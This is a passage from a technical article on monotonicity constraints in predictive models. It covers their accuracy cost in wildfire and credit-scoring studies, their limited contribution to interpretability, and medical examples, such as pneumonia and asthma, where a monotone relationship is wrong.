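
With 10° blocks, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one in the experiment. The proof shows that this can't happen when comparing the best possible models of each kind, but the experiment used models trained on limited data. The constraint may have reduced overfitting, or the difference may be due to chance.

If one set of functions contains another, the best model from the larger set must score at least as high. An unconstrained model should therefore never score lower than a constrained one, and a constrained model should never score lower than one that omits the constrained inputs. Kriuk checked 318 such comparisons and found 18 in the wrong order. Kriuk used these violations to estimate the resolution of the experiment.

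The largest reversal, 0.0220, occurred with 2° blocks when Kriuk added sunlight as an input and required predicted severity to fall as sunlight increased. The score dropped from 0.5850 to 0.5630, although the model could have kept its old score by ignoring sunlight. If training can lose 0.0220 unnecessarily, we shouldn't interpret smaller losses from the constraint, which include those for 2°, 5° and 10° blocks in the table.

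The rule also makes it possible to reject an experiment before training any constrained model:

1. Train a model on all the inputs and another without the inputs to be constrained.
2. If their scores differ by less than the resolution, stop, because the experiment can't measure the price of any constraint on those inputs.
3. Otherwise, train the constrained model. If it scores lower than the model without those inputs by more than the resolution, look for a fault in the training.

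With 5° and 10° blocks, the ablation gaps of 0.0184 and 0.0050 would have ended the experiment at the second step.

The 0.0220 figure is only a rough guide. Kriuk trained every model with the same random seed and considers 0.0220 a lower bound, because different seeds would probably produce larger reversals. But the largest reversal under random splitting was 0.0080, so a single threshold for all splits may be too strict for some of them.

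#### Frequent violations, small price

Kriuk's unconstrained model moved against the textbook direction in about 48% of the tested cases. With coordinates and 2° blocks, enforcing those directions reduced accuracy by only 0.0143. Neither number is enough to tell whether the model has learned the physics, because the violation rate and the loss of accuracy can vary independently.

Suppose the type of fire depends only on humidity, and a model's score also contains a temperature term too small to change any predicted class. If that term decreases as temperature rises, the model violates the temperature constraint in nearly every case. Removing the term fixes all the violations without changing any predicted class.

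### Costs in credit scoring

Monotonicity constraints are more common in credit scoring than in work on wildfires, and boosted trees with constraints are a standard tool there. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained constrained and unconstrained models on five public data sets using the XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost libraries. Both models in each pair had the same training data, test data and range of tuning settings.

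The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Koklev also used the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much worse the constrained model scored, as a percentage of the unconstrained model's score. Each range covers the three libraries, and a negative value means that the constrained model did better.

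| Data set | Training examples | Inputs (constrained) | AUC cost | Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 20 (4) | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 64 (41) | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 23 (9) | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 10 (6) | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 8 (3) | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |

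The constraint significantly reduced AUC in ten of the 15 comparisons. None of the AUC gains were significant. The clearest benefit was a very small improvement of 0.2% in CatBoost's Brier score on Lending Club.

On Polish Bankruptcy, where only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, the AUC understates the loss of accuracy because it depends mostly on the overall ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve, which concentrates on how reliably a model picks out the bankrupt companies, fell by 13.6% to 16.4%, compared with 2–3% for the AUC. The larger loss would matter much more to a bank that wanted to find the few companies in serious trouble.

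Koklev suggests that constraints reduce accuracy only a little on large data sets, and more when there are many constrained inputs relative to the number of examples. Five data sets aren't enough to separate these explanations from others. The constraints didn't significantly reduce accuracy on German Credit, the smallest data set. They reduced it by at most 0.2% on Give Me Some Credit, which had almost as high a share of constrained inputs as Polish Bankruptcy. Koklev also split each data set into training and test data only once. The confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test cases, so a different training sample could change the losses in accuracy by more than the intervals indicate.

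Koklev also reversed every constraint and retrained XGBoost. The average AUC loss rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on the Give Me Some Credit dataset it rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. Koklev didn't report ablation gaps, the AUC lost by removing the constrained inputs, but Kriuk's result gives a lower bound on them because even a wrong constraint can't lower AUC by more than the ablation gap. Removing the six constrained inputs in Give Me Some Credit would therefore lower AUC by at least about 21%, apart from estimation error. The correct constraints lost at most about 1% of what these inputs contribute to AUC, which is good evidence that the constraints' directions were right and that the loss wasn't small merely because of shielding.

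On Polish Bankruptcy, the reversed constraints reduce accuracy only 1.6 times as much as the intended ones. One possible reason is shielding, since the inputs are financial ratios calculated from the same accounts and the 23 unconstrained ratios may contain much of the information in the 41 constrained ones. Another is that several of the intended directions are wrong for part of the range. Training a model without the 41 constrained ratios would help to distinguish the two. If removing them did not reduce accuracy much more than the intended constraints do, that would suggest that the directions fit the data badly.

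### The price of stricter rules

Koklev applied the constraint to the model's inputs, but lenders often calculate these inputs from months of payment records. Some useful summaries, such as trends, can fall when a customer's debt in one month rises, as in the earlier example of credit use over three months. Lenders who want the guarantee to cover the monthly records must leave these summaries out.

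Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, measured what such restrictions cost on American Express data for 458,913 customers, with up to 13 monthly statements each. The score averages two quantities: a measure of how well the model ranks all customers, and the share of all defaulters who are among the 4% of customers it considers riskiest. On randomly held-out customers, an unconstrained boosted-tree model with 188 columns of calculated inputs scored 0.7829. Tan then imposed increasingly strict rules:

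- Keeping only the 87 columns with a clear direction, and constraining all of them, lowered the score by about 0.014.
- Keeping only summaries of 15 payment and risk measures, and constraining all of those, lowered it by about 0.090.

Both figures include the effect of removing columns, as Tan did, so they overstate the loss from monotonicity itself. In the first case, adding the constraints and removing 101 columns together caused a loss of only 0.014, so most of the 0.090 loss in the second case probably comes from the information that the summaries omit.

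Tan tested one such omission separately. Each of the 15 summaries combined the last value, average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of a measure over time. The standard deviation can fall when a customer's low month rises towards the average, so a strict monotonicity guarantee on the monthly values excludes it. Leaving it out lowered the score by 0.0093 to 0.0100, about as much as the 87-column rule did.

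The unconstrained model scored higher but violated monotonicity. Tan raised single inputs whose expected effect on risk had a clear direction. The unconstrained model's predicted risk moved the wrong way in 9.1% to 15.2% of cases, depending on the group of customers and the columns tested, while the constrained models had no such violations.

### Neural networks on simulated data

With real data, nobody knows whether the true relationship is monotone. Tan's companion study, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, avoids this problem with simulated payment histories in which default risk always rises with the amounts owed. Tan simulated five mechanisms, each with 50,000 training histories of 24 months, and compared one monotone and two unconstrained recurrent networks, which read a history month by month.

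The monotone network's AUC ranged from 0.0004 below to 0.0023 above that of the better unconstrained network. Allowing for uncertainty, it was at most 0.0017 behind either unconstrained network on any mechanism. This is close to a best case for the constraint, because the prior was true and the simulated risk depended on the same two quantities the monotone network tracks: a weighted average of recent amounts and the highest amount so far.

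The study also included a monotone lattice. Tan gave the lattice and an unconstrained neural network the same five summaries of each history: the sum, mean, maximum, minimum and last value. The AUC differences were again small:

| Simulated risk depends on | Monotone lattice | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Recent amounts | 0.8185 | 0.8212 |
| Highest amount | 0.7534 | 0.7533 |
| Both | 0.8450 | 0.8450 |
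| Highest amount above a threshold | 0.7139 | 0.7139 |
| Both, with diminishing effects | 0.8709 | 0.8710 |

The largest difference, 0.0027, is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Tan's lattice was also more restricted than necessary because it allowed no negative product terms. It couldn't represent a function such as $x[1] + x[2] - 0.5\,x[1]x[2]$, which is monotone when both inputs are between 0 and 1. A lattice that used the full ordering rule might have made the difference even smaller.

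The unconstrained networks were barely more accurate than the constrained ones, but they still violated monotonicity. When Tan randomly raised the amounts owed, the networks' predicted risk fell in 8.6% to 13.7% of cases for the mechanism that depended on the highest amount, and in 31.9% to 40.5% for the mechanism with the threshold.

### When the current model is already monotone

All these comparisons measure the accuracy lost by moving from an unconstrained model to a monotone one. Tan argues that this is often the wrong comparison for lenders. Many already calculate monotone summaries, such as the average and highest balance over several months, and feed them to boosted trees with monotonicity constraints. That combination is already monotone end to end, so switching to a new monotone model doesn't strengthen the guarantee, and the constraint causes no further loss of accuracy. For these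 lenders, the useful comparison is between the new model and the monotone one they already use.

Tan calls this *matched admissibility* and uses it to measure the value of learning the summaries from data instead of fixing them in advance. With fixed summaries, an analyst chooses a few rates at which old debts lose their influence, while the monotone recurrent network learns its own rate. On the simulated data, the two approaches predicted about equally well when the true rate was close to a rate on the analyst's list. When the true rate was far from all of them, the fixed summaries' AUC was up to 0.019 lower. The learned version never beat the strongest set of fixed summaries by more than 0.004.

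On the American Express data, learned features helped more when the rest of the model was more restricted. Adding three learned monotone features to the 15 constrained summaries raised the score on randomly held-out customers by 0.0043 to 0.0051, about 5% of the 0.090 lost by keeping only the summaries. When Tan added 48 learned features to the unconstrained model with 188 columns, the score rose by 0.0011, which wasn't distinguishable from zero.

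## What can a person read from these models?

A lender may accept slightly lower accuracy for a model its staff can understand. Many researchers call monotone models interpretable, but they use the word for several different properties.

People may call a model interpretable because its *parameters have a meaning*, such as the prices in the table of the two-input car lattice. They may also mean that it has *plots a person can check*, such as a curve of one car's price against its distance, or that *a statement about its behaviour holds everywhere*, such as "more income never hurts".

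A model can have one of these properties without the others. Every entry of an unconstrained lattice is still a price, but the price may rise with distance. A solver can prove that a large network is monotone, but a reader can learn very little from the network's weights. Plots require only a model's outputs, so anyone who can run a model can draw them, even for a random forest.

### What users looked at

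Gupta and colleagues worked with about 50 users on about a dozen real problems, each with a fairly small number of meaningful inputs. They report that users often checked the calibrators, which helped them find unexpected behaviour and faulty inputs. The researchers had expected users to read the lattices too, but users seldom looked at the lattices' vertex values, which became less useful as the number of inputs grew.

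The size of the tables may explain this. The web page model with 16 inputs has 65,536 vertex values, and reading them all at ten seconds each would take 182 hours. Each value also describes an extreme case, in which every input is at one end of its range.

To understand interactions, users preferred plots of the output against two inputs, with the other inputs fixed or averaged. They also looked up individual examples to check interactions they expected. They commonly checked how closely the output correlated with each calibrated input. If the correlation was low, the input was unimportant or, if removing it reduced accuracy, mattered mainly in combination with others.

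When a model was retrained, users likewise preferred to look at cases that the old and new models scored differently, such as videos that the new model had moved up or down. Two lattices with the same inputs and grid can be compared entry by entry, which Gupta and colleagues list as an advantage of look-up tables, but users rarely wanted to do this except with very small models.

The direction guarantees were more useful. Knowing whether the output rises or falls with each input helped users feel that they understood the model and could predict its behaviour. Some users worried about cases that no test set covered, and the guarantees made them more confident that the model would behave reasonably there.

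These observations come from experience, not a controlled study. Gupta and colleagues designed the models themselves and published no counts or test scores. Users who feel they can predict a model may still predict it badly.

### Why a monotone plot has one threshold

A *sensitivity plot* shows how the output for one case changes when a single input changes and the others stay fixed. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a lattice makes a yes-or-no decision, and its output is below the decision threshold when the input is 0.67. The curve reaches the threshold at 0.84, so the input would have to rise at least that far to change the decision.

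The words "at least" depend on monotonicity. Write $f(v)$ for the output when the input has the value $v$, and $t$ for the decision threshold. If $f(v) \ge t$ and $v' \ge v$, then

$$f(v') \ge f(v) \ge t.$$

Because the constraint keeps the curve from decreasing, the curve can't drop back below the threshold after crossing it. Every value above an accepted value is therefore also accepted. Without the constraint, the curve might cross the threshold at 0.84, fall below it at 0.90 and cross it again at 0.97.

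A person can also easily find a single threshold without drawing the plot. They first test the input's highest possible value. If the model still rejects the case, no change to this input alone can reverse the decision. Otherwise, they test the midpoint between the current value and the highest one, keep the half that contains the threshold, and repeat. Ten such steps narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. With an unconstrained model, the decision could change back and forth between any two tested values.

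This matters to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed five or more. An applicant with one year in the job could learn that three would be enough, reapply with five, and be rejected again despite having done more than the advice required.

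People seldom hit a target exactly. A pay rise, for example, may be smaller or larger than the applicant hoped. If the score is monotonically increasing in income, a smaller rise can't lower it and a larger one can't undo the benefit. Monotonicity also helps when a lender gives only a list of reasons. Barocas and colleagues point out that an applicant given the reason "length of employment" can't tell whether the period was too short or too long. If the lender has published the direction of each constraint, the applicant can tell which it was.

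The threshold still applies only while the other inputs stay the same, but a new job that raises income also resets the length of employment. Retraining the model can also move the threshold, even if the direction of the effect stays the same. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat such advice as a promise, so that the lender would have to grant the loan if the applicant made the recommended changes, whatever the new model predicted.

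A plot that averages over many cases can hide violations of monotonicity. Suppose a model predicts that a more advanced cancer lowers the chance of survival by ten percentage points for 80% of patients but raises it by five points for the rest. The average falls by seven points, so the plot looks right even though the model gets the direction wrong for one patient in five. If the model is monotone, every individual curve has the right direction, and so does every average.

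Violations of monotonicity can be large enough to appear even in a model's average predictions. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained boosted trees on data from 68,345 patients to predict survival ten years after prostate cancer treatment. The average predictions rose and fell irregularly with tumour stage and two other measures of the disease, including at values with plenty of training data. Constraints based on a survey of five clinicians removed these reversals, and the AUC was 0.77 with and without the constraints.

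### What depth removes

In a single lattice, each side of the table belongs to one named input. In a deep lattice network, a linear embedding mixes the inputs first, so each side may belong to a weighted sum. Suppose one sum is

$$z = 0.5\,x[1] + 0.5\,x[2],$$

where $x[1]$ is the safety rating and $x[2]$ is the reversed distance from the car lattice. A five-star car with 200,000 km has $z = 0.5$, and so does a car with no stars and no kilometres. A grid point at $z = 0.5$ therefore describes both cars and many others.

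Some vertices may not describe any car. If a lattice takes $z$ and the rating as inputs, one of its vertices is at $z = 0$ and $x[1] = 1$. But a five-star car always has a $z$ of at least 0.5, so no car matches that vertex unless a calibrator between the layers shifts the values. Even when a vertex does match a car, its value is no longer a price, because later layers rescale it and combine it with other values.

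Each first calibrator in a deep lattice network (DLN) still acts on one named input, but it shows less about that input's effect than a calibrator in a single lattice does. In a single multilinear lattice with two grid points per input, the calibrator for distance alone sets the shape of the price curve. In a DLN, later calibrators and lattices can bend the curve again, so an input with a smooth first calibrator may still have a very uneven effect.

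All 57 parameters of the ad–query lattice describe named inputs. In the Rater Score DLN, the first calibrators have 1,000 of the 81,601 parameters, just over 1%. Another 4,500 are weights that connect the calibrated inputs to the sums. Each weight has a clear position in the network, but an input's overall effect depends on 450 of them and on every layer that follows.

"Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions" says that monotonicity makes the whole network more interpretable and easier to debug. The paper bases this claim on the guaranteed direction of each constrained input's effect, which holds at any depth. Its experiments measure only prediction error. Sensitivity plots, two-input plots and comparisons of individual examples also work for a deep lattice network (DLN). Judging by the users in the 2016 study, depth mostly removes something people seldom read, but the loss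 of informative calibrators is more serious.

In an ensemble of small lattices, each vertex still describes a combination of named inputs, but its value is only one contribution to the prediction. With 350 lattices, a reader would have to add up 350 contributions to explain one score.

### Comparison with additive models

An *additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

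$$f(x) = b + g_1(x[1]) + \dots + g_D(x[D]).$$

With 20 inputs, the entire model is 20 curves and the constant $b$. To make a prediction by hand, a person reads one value from each curve and adds these values to $b$. The curve for distance has the same shape for every car, whereas a lattice's sensitivity plot can have a different slope for each car.

However, additive models leave out interactions. In the car lattice, five stars add €3,000 to the price at 200,000 km and €4,000 at 0 km. An additive model has to use the same amount at both mileages. The closest fit to the four entries uses €3,500 and is off by €250 on each.

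How much this matters depends on the task. *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code* (2021) compares tree-based models with and without interactions on four data sets:

| Data set and measure | With interactions | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, AUC | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| FICO credit data, root mean squared error | 3.128 | 3.495 |
| MSLR-WEB30K web search, quality of top five results | 0.485 | 0.442 |
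| CWS, quality of top five results | 0.461 | 0.460 |

Higher is better for every measure except the FICO error. Leaving out interactions made almost no difference on COMPAS and CWS, but it raised the error on FICO by 12% and lowered the ranking score on MSLR-WEB30K by 9%.

Gupta and colleagues made a similar comparison on their ad–query task. An additive model built from hundreds of one-split trees was 75.4% accurate, while the lattice reached 78.7%. Interactions can't explain the whole gap, because a linear model, which also has no interactions, reached 77.2%. The additive model's scores changed in steps, so many ads received identical scores, and small input errors could make a score jump.

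An additive model can include interactions between selected pairs of inputs by adding a surface for each pair. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recommends additive models for data with no more than pairwise interactions. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so a model that included them all would be difficult to read, though each surface would be a complete part of the model. A two-input plot of a large lattice shows only a slice, which can change when a third input changes.

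Additive models aren't automatically monotone, but constraining each curve makes them so. Readable curves alone don't ensure sensible behaviour. In *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, an ordinary additive neural network trained on the FICO data violated a rule about which of two inputs should matter more. Comparing the two curves could reveal the error, but nothing in the network's design prevented it.

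### Does monotonicity make a model interpretable?

In *MonoNet*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) argue that complex models are hard to interpret because their inputs interact. If the output is monotone in an input, they say, we can reason about that input's effect independently of the others, much as in a linear model. In *Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) also say monotonicity helps interpretation, because people can extrapolate from a relationship whose direction never changes. To understand a model, in their view, a person must at least be able to work out in their head how it would respond.

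Monotonicity lets people pass part of this test. They can predict the direction of a response, but its size may still depend on every other input. Suppose two credit models use income and savings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and accept scores of at least 0.5:

$$f_1 = 0.8 \times \text{income} + 0.2 \times \text{savings}, \qquad f_2 = 0.2 \times \text{income} + 0.8 \times \text{savings}.$$

An applicant with an income of 0.3 and savings of 0.7 scores 0.38 in the first model and 0.62 in the second, and only the second model accepts the applicant. In both models, the score increases with income and with savings. Someone who knows only this can't tell which model will accept the applicant or which input matters more.

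The directions of the constraints also can't explain an individual decision. "More income never hurts" is true for both the applicants a model accepts and those it rejects. To explain a rejection, the lender has to say how this applicant's inputs produced the score. Selbst and Barocas add that even a person who can reproduce a model's outputs may not know why the model behaves as it does. A large number of inputs makes this harder to work out, whether or not the model is monotone in them.

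Rudin and colleagues list monotonicity among constraints that can make a model easier to understand, along with using few inputs and obeying physical laws. But they warn that a model that meets such constraints may still not be interpretable enough to use. For most tabular problems, they prefer models whose full calculations people can understand. A small calibrated lattice comes close to this standard, but a large DLN doesn't.

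Some of the appeal of monotone models may come from familiarity. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) cites Rüping's warning that people tend to find a fact understandable if they already know it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) distinguishes *comprehensibility*, which is whether the user can follow the model at all, from *justifiability*, which is higher when the model violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge.

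Credit scoring shows how much people value justifiability. According to Tan, validation teams would reject a scorecard that lowers the estimated risk when a borrower uses more of their credit limit, however well it fits the data. A team may understand such a scorecard and still reject it because they can't justify it.

A constraint can even hide a pattern that a reader would want to know about. If a calibrator is flat between 40,000 and 80,000 km, distance may have no effect there, or the recorded prices may rise and the constraint may have averaged them out, as in the four-car example of isotonic regression. Gupta and colleagues found that monotone plots made problems with the data easier to spot, probably because the plots have fewer random bumps. But some bumps are evidence of a missing input, such as whether the car has a new gearbox. Plotting an unconstrained model beside the constrained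 one helps to find these bumps.

Monotonicity therefore makes a model partly interpretable. A monotonicity guarantee gives people true and useful information about the model, but it doesn't explain how the model reached a prediction. Rudin and colleagues argue that interpretability lets people decide whether to trust a model, rather than creating trust itself. The guarantee helps them decide by ruling out one kind of error.

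### What the user studies measured

A search found no controlled user studies of lattices or DLNs. The closest evidence comes from doctors who judged other kinds of monotone model.

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, studied short lists of rules that screen patients for early dementia. Without constraints, some rules made little medical sense. One treated not knowing the date or the name of a nearby street as signs that a patient was normal. Requiring wrong answers to count only towards impairment removed such rules. Accuracy was 90.7% with this constraint and 90.6% without it.

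Two neurologists then rated 16 lists of each kind, in random order, by how willing they would be to follow them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average ratings were:

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, but Neurologist 2 had no connection with it. The two kinds of list were about equally long, so length can't explain much of the difference. For both neurologists, the ratings were also more closely related to the number of violations than to the number of conditions in a list. In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), the same researchers used two medical data sets and again found that experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules.

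Both kinds of list were short enough to read, so these results are mainly evidence that the experts preferred rules that agreed with their knowledge. They don't show that the experts understood the constrained rules better.

Vallon and colleagues tested clinicians' preferences using more complex models, boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints. They trained both versions on 400 patients at a time, a sample size at which the two performed similarly. Six clinicians compared the models' predictions for 36 patients each, or 216 in total. For each patient, they saw one chart per model, showing the five inputs that contributed most to its prediction, and chose the prediction they thought was better. They did not know how the models differed.

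The more the two models' explanations differed, the more often the clinicians chose the constrained model's. Each additional unit of difference raised the odds of that choice by about a third ($p = 0.031$). Only one clinician judged each patient, so the experiment can't show how much clinicians would agree about the same case. It also tested which explanation clinicians preferred, not whether they could use it to predict the model's behaviour.

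To test understanding directly, researchers could show people a model, change a case's inputs and ask them to predict the new output. Comparing results for constrained and unconstrained lattices of the same size would measure how much monotonicity helps. Asking for the size of the change as well as its direction would show whether people had learned more than the constraint, which gives only the direction.

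## Which real relationships does monotonicity get wrong?

Experts may prefer a model that agrees with what they know, but a monotonicity constraint helps only if the real relationship runs in one direction. Many relationships do, including some that look too complicated for a simple rule.

When Gupta and colleagues trained a model to match business listings, they required its score to increase with the similarity of the two names and of the two locations. Two pizza places may share an address because one closed and the other opened there. Their locations match, but their names don't, so they are different businesses. Two Starbucks cafés on opposite sides of a London street have the same name, but they are different businesses too. A lattice can handle both cases by giving a high score only when both similarities are high:

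| | Different names | Same name |
|---|---|---|
| Different locations | 0 | 0 |
| Same location | 0 | 1 |

A better name match adds 1 if the locations match and nothing if they differ. The effect is never negative, so the table satisfies both constraints. A linear model reached 66.6% accuracy on this task, compared with 81.9% for the monotone lattice. Gupta and colleagues attribute the linear model's poor result to interactions like this one between name and location.

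### Sign reversal

Monotonicity does rule out *sign reversal*, an interaction in which one input raises the outcome in some contexts and lowers it in others. The simplest example is the *exclusive or*, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that either of two drugs cures a disease, but that they cancel each other out when a patient takes both:

| | Without drug B | With drug B |
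|---|---|---|
| Without drug A | 0 | 1 |
| With drug A | 1 | 0 |

An unconstrained lattice can copy this table and make no errors. Now require the output to be increasing in both inputs, and assume equal numbers of patients in the four groups. The value for both drugs may not be lower than the value for drug A alone, so we pool these two and get (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2. But the value for drug B alone is still 1, which is also too high. Pooling all three gives (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. The value for no drugs can stay at 0, so the best monotone lattice has the values 0, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Its mean squared error is

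$$\frac{0 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac49}{4} = \frac16.$$

A model that always predicts 1/2 has an error of 1/4, so the monotone lattice removes only a third of that error. The lattice also predicts a two-thirds chance of a cure for patients who take both drugs, when in fact they have none.

A deeper network wouldn't help, because every model that is increasing in both inputs has to put these four outputs in the same order. Changing the directions doesn't help either, because by symmetry the best error is 1/6 for every combination of increasing and decreasing constraints. Dropping one of the two constraints lowers it only to 1/8.

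### Curves with a peak or trough

The effect of a single input can also change direction as that input increases. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used an additive model with a few pairwise interactions to estimate the risk of death for 14,199 patients with pneumonia. Its curves show risk in points. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which raises a 10% risk to about 23%.

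A diastolic blood pressure between 20 and 50, below the normal range of 60 to 80, added as much as a full point. Risk was low at body temperatures from 36°C to 40°C, somewhat higher between 32°C and 36°C, and much higher above 40.5°C.

Suppose equal numbers of patients have low, normal and high blood pressure, and 20%, 10% and 20% of them die. A model that must be increasing in blood pressure averages the first two groups and predicts 15%, 15% and 20%. A decreasing model predicts 20%, 15% and 15%. The two models fit equally well, and each underestimates the risk for one of the high-risk groups.

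Whether a constraint is right also depends on the outcome. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich reasonably assumed that a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. The same assumption would be wrong for mortality, because very thin people also die younger on average. If experts know that a curve falls and then rises, they can impose that shape instead. Otherwise, they can leave the input unconstrained.

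Some turning points are probably not real. In the pneumonia model, risk appeared to drop after the age of 100, but very few patients were over 95, and the error bars were wide enough to allow a flat curve. Caruana and colleagues suspected mild overfitting, though they mentioned that some people may be genetically better able to survive into old age. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) describes a similar case with the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which 3 is the deepest coma. Without a constraint, patients who scored 3 appeared to be at less risk than those who scored 6. The paper calls this a realistic reflection of the training data but uses a constraint to remove it, because it contradicts medical knowledge.

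### Directions that depend on context

Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 30% to 20% in severe cases of a disease, but its side effects raise the risk from 5% to 10% in mild cases. If a model must never predict a higher risk with the drug than without it, and half the mild cases in its training data took the drug, it predicts a 7.5% risk for mild cases with or without the drug. Its predictions for severe cases are still correct, but it misses the doubled risk in mild cases.

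If the data record which patients have the severe form, the developer can split the drug into two inputs, one for each group, and constrain them in opposite directions. This doesn't work if nobody knows which patients the drug harms.

Caruana and colleagues found an interaction of this kind between age and cancer. The risk of dying from pneumonia rose with age in patients without cancer, but among cancer patients the interaction added most to the risk of the youngest, probably because childhood and adult cancers differ. The model adds this interaction to a separate age curve, which rises by about 0.6 points. The interaction ranges only from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the two roughly cancel out for cancer patients. Their total risk may fall only slightly with age, if at all, so requiring risk to rise with age might do little harm here.

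### Data that reflect past decisions

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project to identify low-risk patients who could recover at home. On one of the project's data sets, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another, less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The hospitals had sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well.

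The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, in which case a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could change its asthma coefficient by hand.

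When Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later, they found the asthma effect again. In their model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

#### Would a constraint have repaired the model?

If the developers had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, the best permitted fit would usually give asthma no effect, because asthmatics died less often in the data. An asthmatic would then get the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. This is safer than a lower score, but it's still wrong, because asthmatics who stay at home have a much higher risk. A constraint sets only the sign of an effect, and these records contain little information about how large this effect would be without intensive care. An expert would have to supply the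 size, for example by redrawing the asthma curve, as Caruana and colleagues suggest.

The model may also recover the forbidden effect from other inputs, as in Kriuk's shielding. Caruana warned that this happens when a developer constrains only one of two identical inputs. The warning appears in *Monotone models*, an online discussion in which Garve asked the developers of a library for additive models to support monotonicity constraints.

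For example, suppose the records contain an asthma diagnosis and an inhaler prescription, and the same patients always have both. Together they lower the predicted risk by one point. If we constrain only the diagnosis, the model can give it no effect and subtract the whole point for the inhaler. The model is then monotone in the diagnosis, but every asthmatic gets the same low score as before.

For this reason, the documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* generally recommends training without constraints and then making individual curves monotone. In the example, an unconstrained model might divide the effect equally, with half a point for each input. Flattening the diagnosis curve then removes half of the effect and leaves the other half visible in the inhaler curve. Garve objected that editing a finished model changes what it learned, and that users should deal with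 correlated inputs themselves. Editing is also limited because InterpretML's function doesn't change pairwise interactions. The developers make an exception to their recommendation when the true relationship is certainly monotone, as in some physical systems.

Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, measured how constraints affect models trained on this kind of data. They trained boosted trees on 435 patients from a British trial to predict whether bladder cancer would return. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the least advanced stage, Ta, but in only 28.4% at stage T1 and 18.8% at stage Tis. The likely reason is that doctors treated the more dangerous tumours more aggressively, but the trial had no suitable measure of treatment intensity to test this.

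Abbas and colleagues constrained seven of the 18 inputs, including stage, so that worse disease could never lower the predicted risk. The AUC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference that wasn't significant. But the constrained model almost stopped using the inputs for which worse disease had lowered the predicted risk. Tumour grade fell to 15th in importance, stage to 17th, and carcinoma in situ (a flat but aggressive type of tumour) to last.

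They consider this the correct result, because an apparent benefit of advanced disease would disappear in a clinic that assigned treatment differently. That is a good argument against the unconstrained model. But the equal AUC doesn't show that the constrained model would do better in such a clinic, because all the test patients came from the same trial. Abbas and colleagues removed combined inputs that repeated the stage or carcinoma in situ, but the other free inputs could still carry some of the same pattern.

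A constraint would therefore have removed the most obvious danger from the pneumonia model without correcting its estimate for asthmatics. If the developers had only ever trained models with asthma constrained, they might not have noticed that their records reflected treatment decisions. They would then have had no reason to question what the model learned about chest pain or lung disease.

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the original as a good model for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under current care, which includes sending asthmatics to intensive care. For that purpose, the constraint would make a correct prediction worse.

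### Proxies whose meaning changes

An input is often a proxy for something not measured directly. In a second study, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on the records of 195,901 patients to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, probably because they are a sign of illness, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and already received regular outpatient care.

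Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their YouTube model, whose constraints can't fully describe human preferences. A video with many views is usually a good one to recommend, but at some point a very popular video loses its appeal.

On a plot, such a proxy looks the same as a true peak, but the remedy can be different. If the hospital model had a separate input for dialysis, risk might rise with the number of visits among patients not on dialysis, and a monotonicity constraint on visits could then be correct. Adding inputs would not justify such a constraint on body temperature, because 41°C would still be dangerous.

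### How people choose the wrong direction

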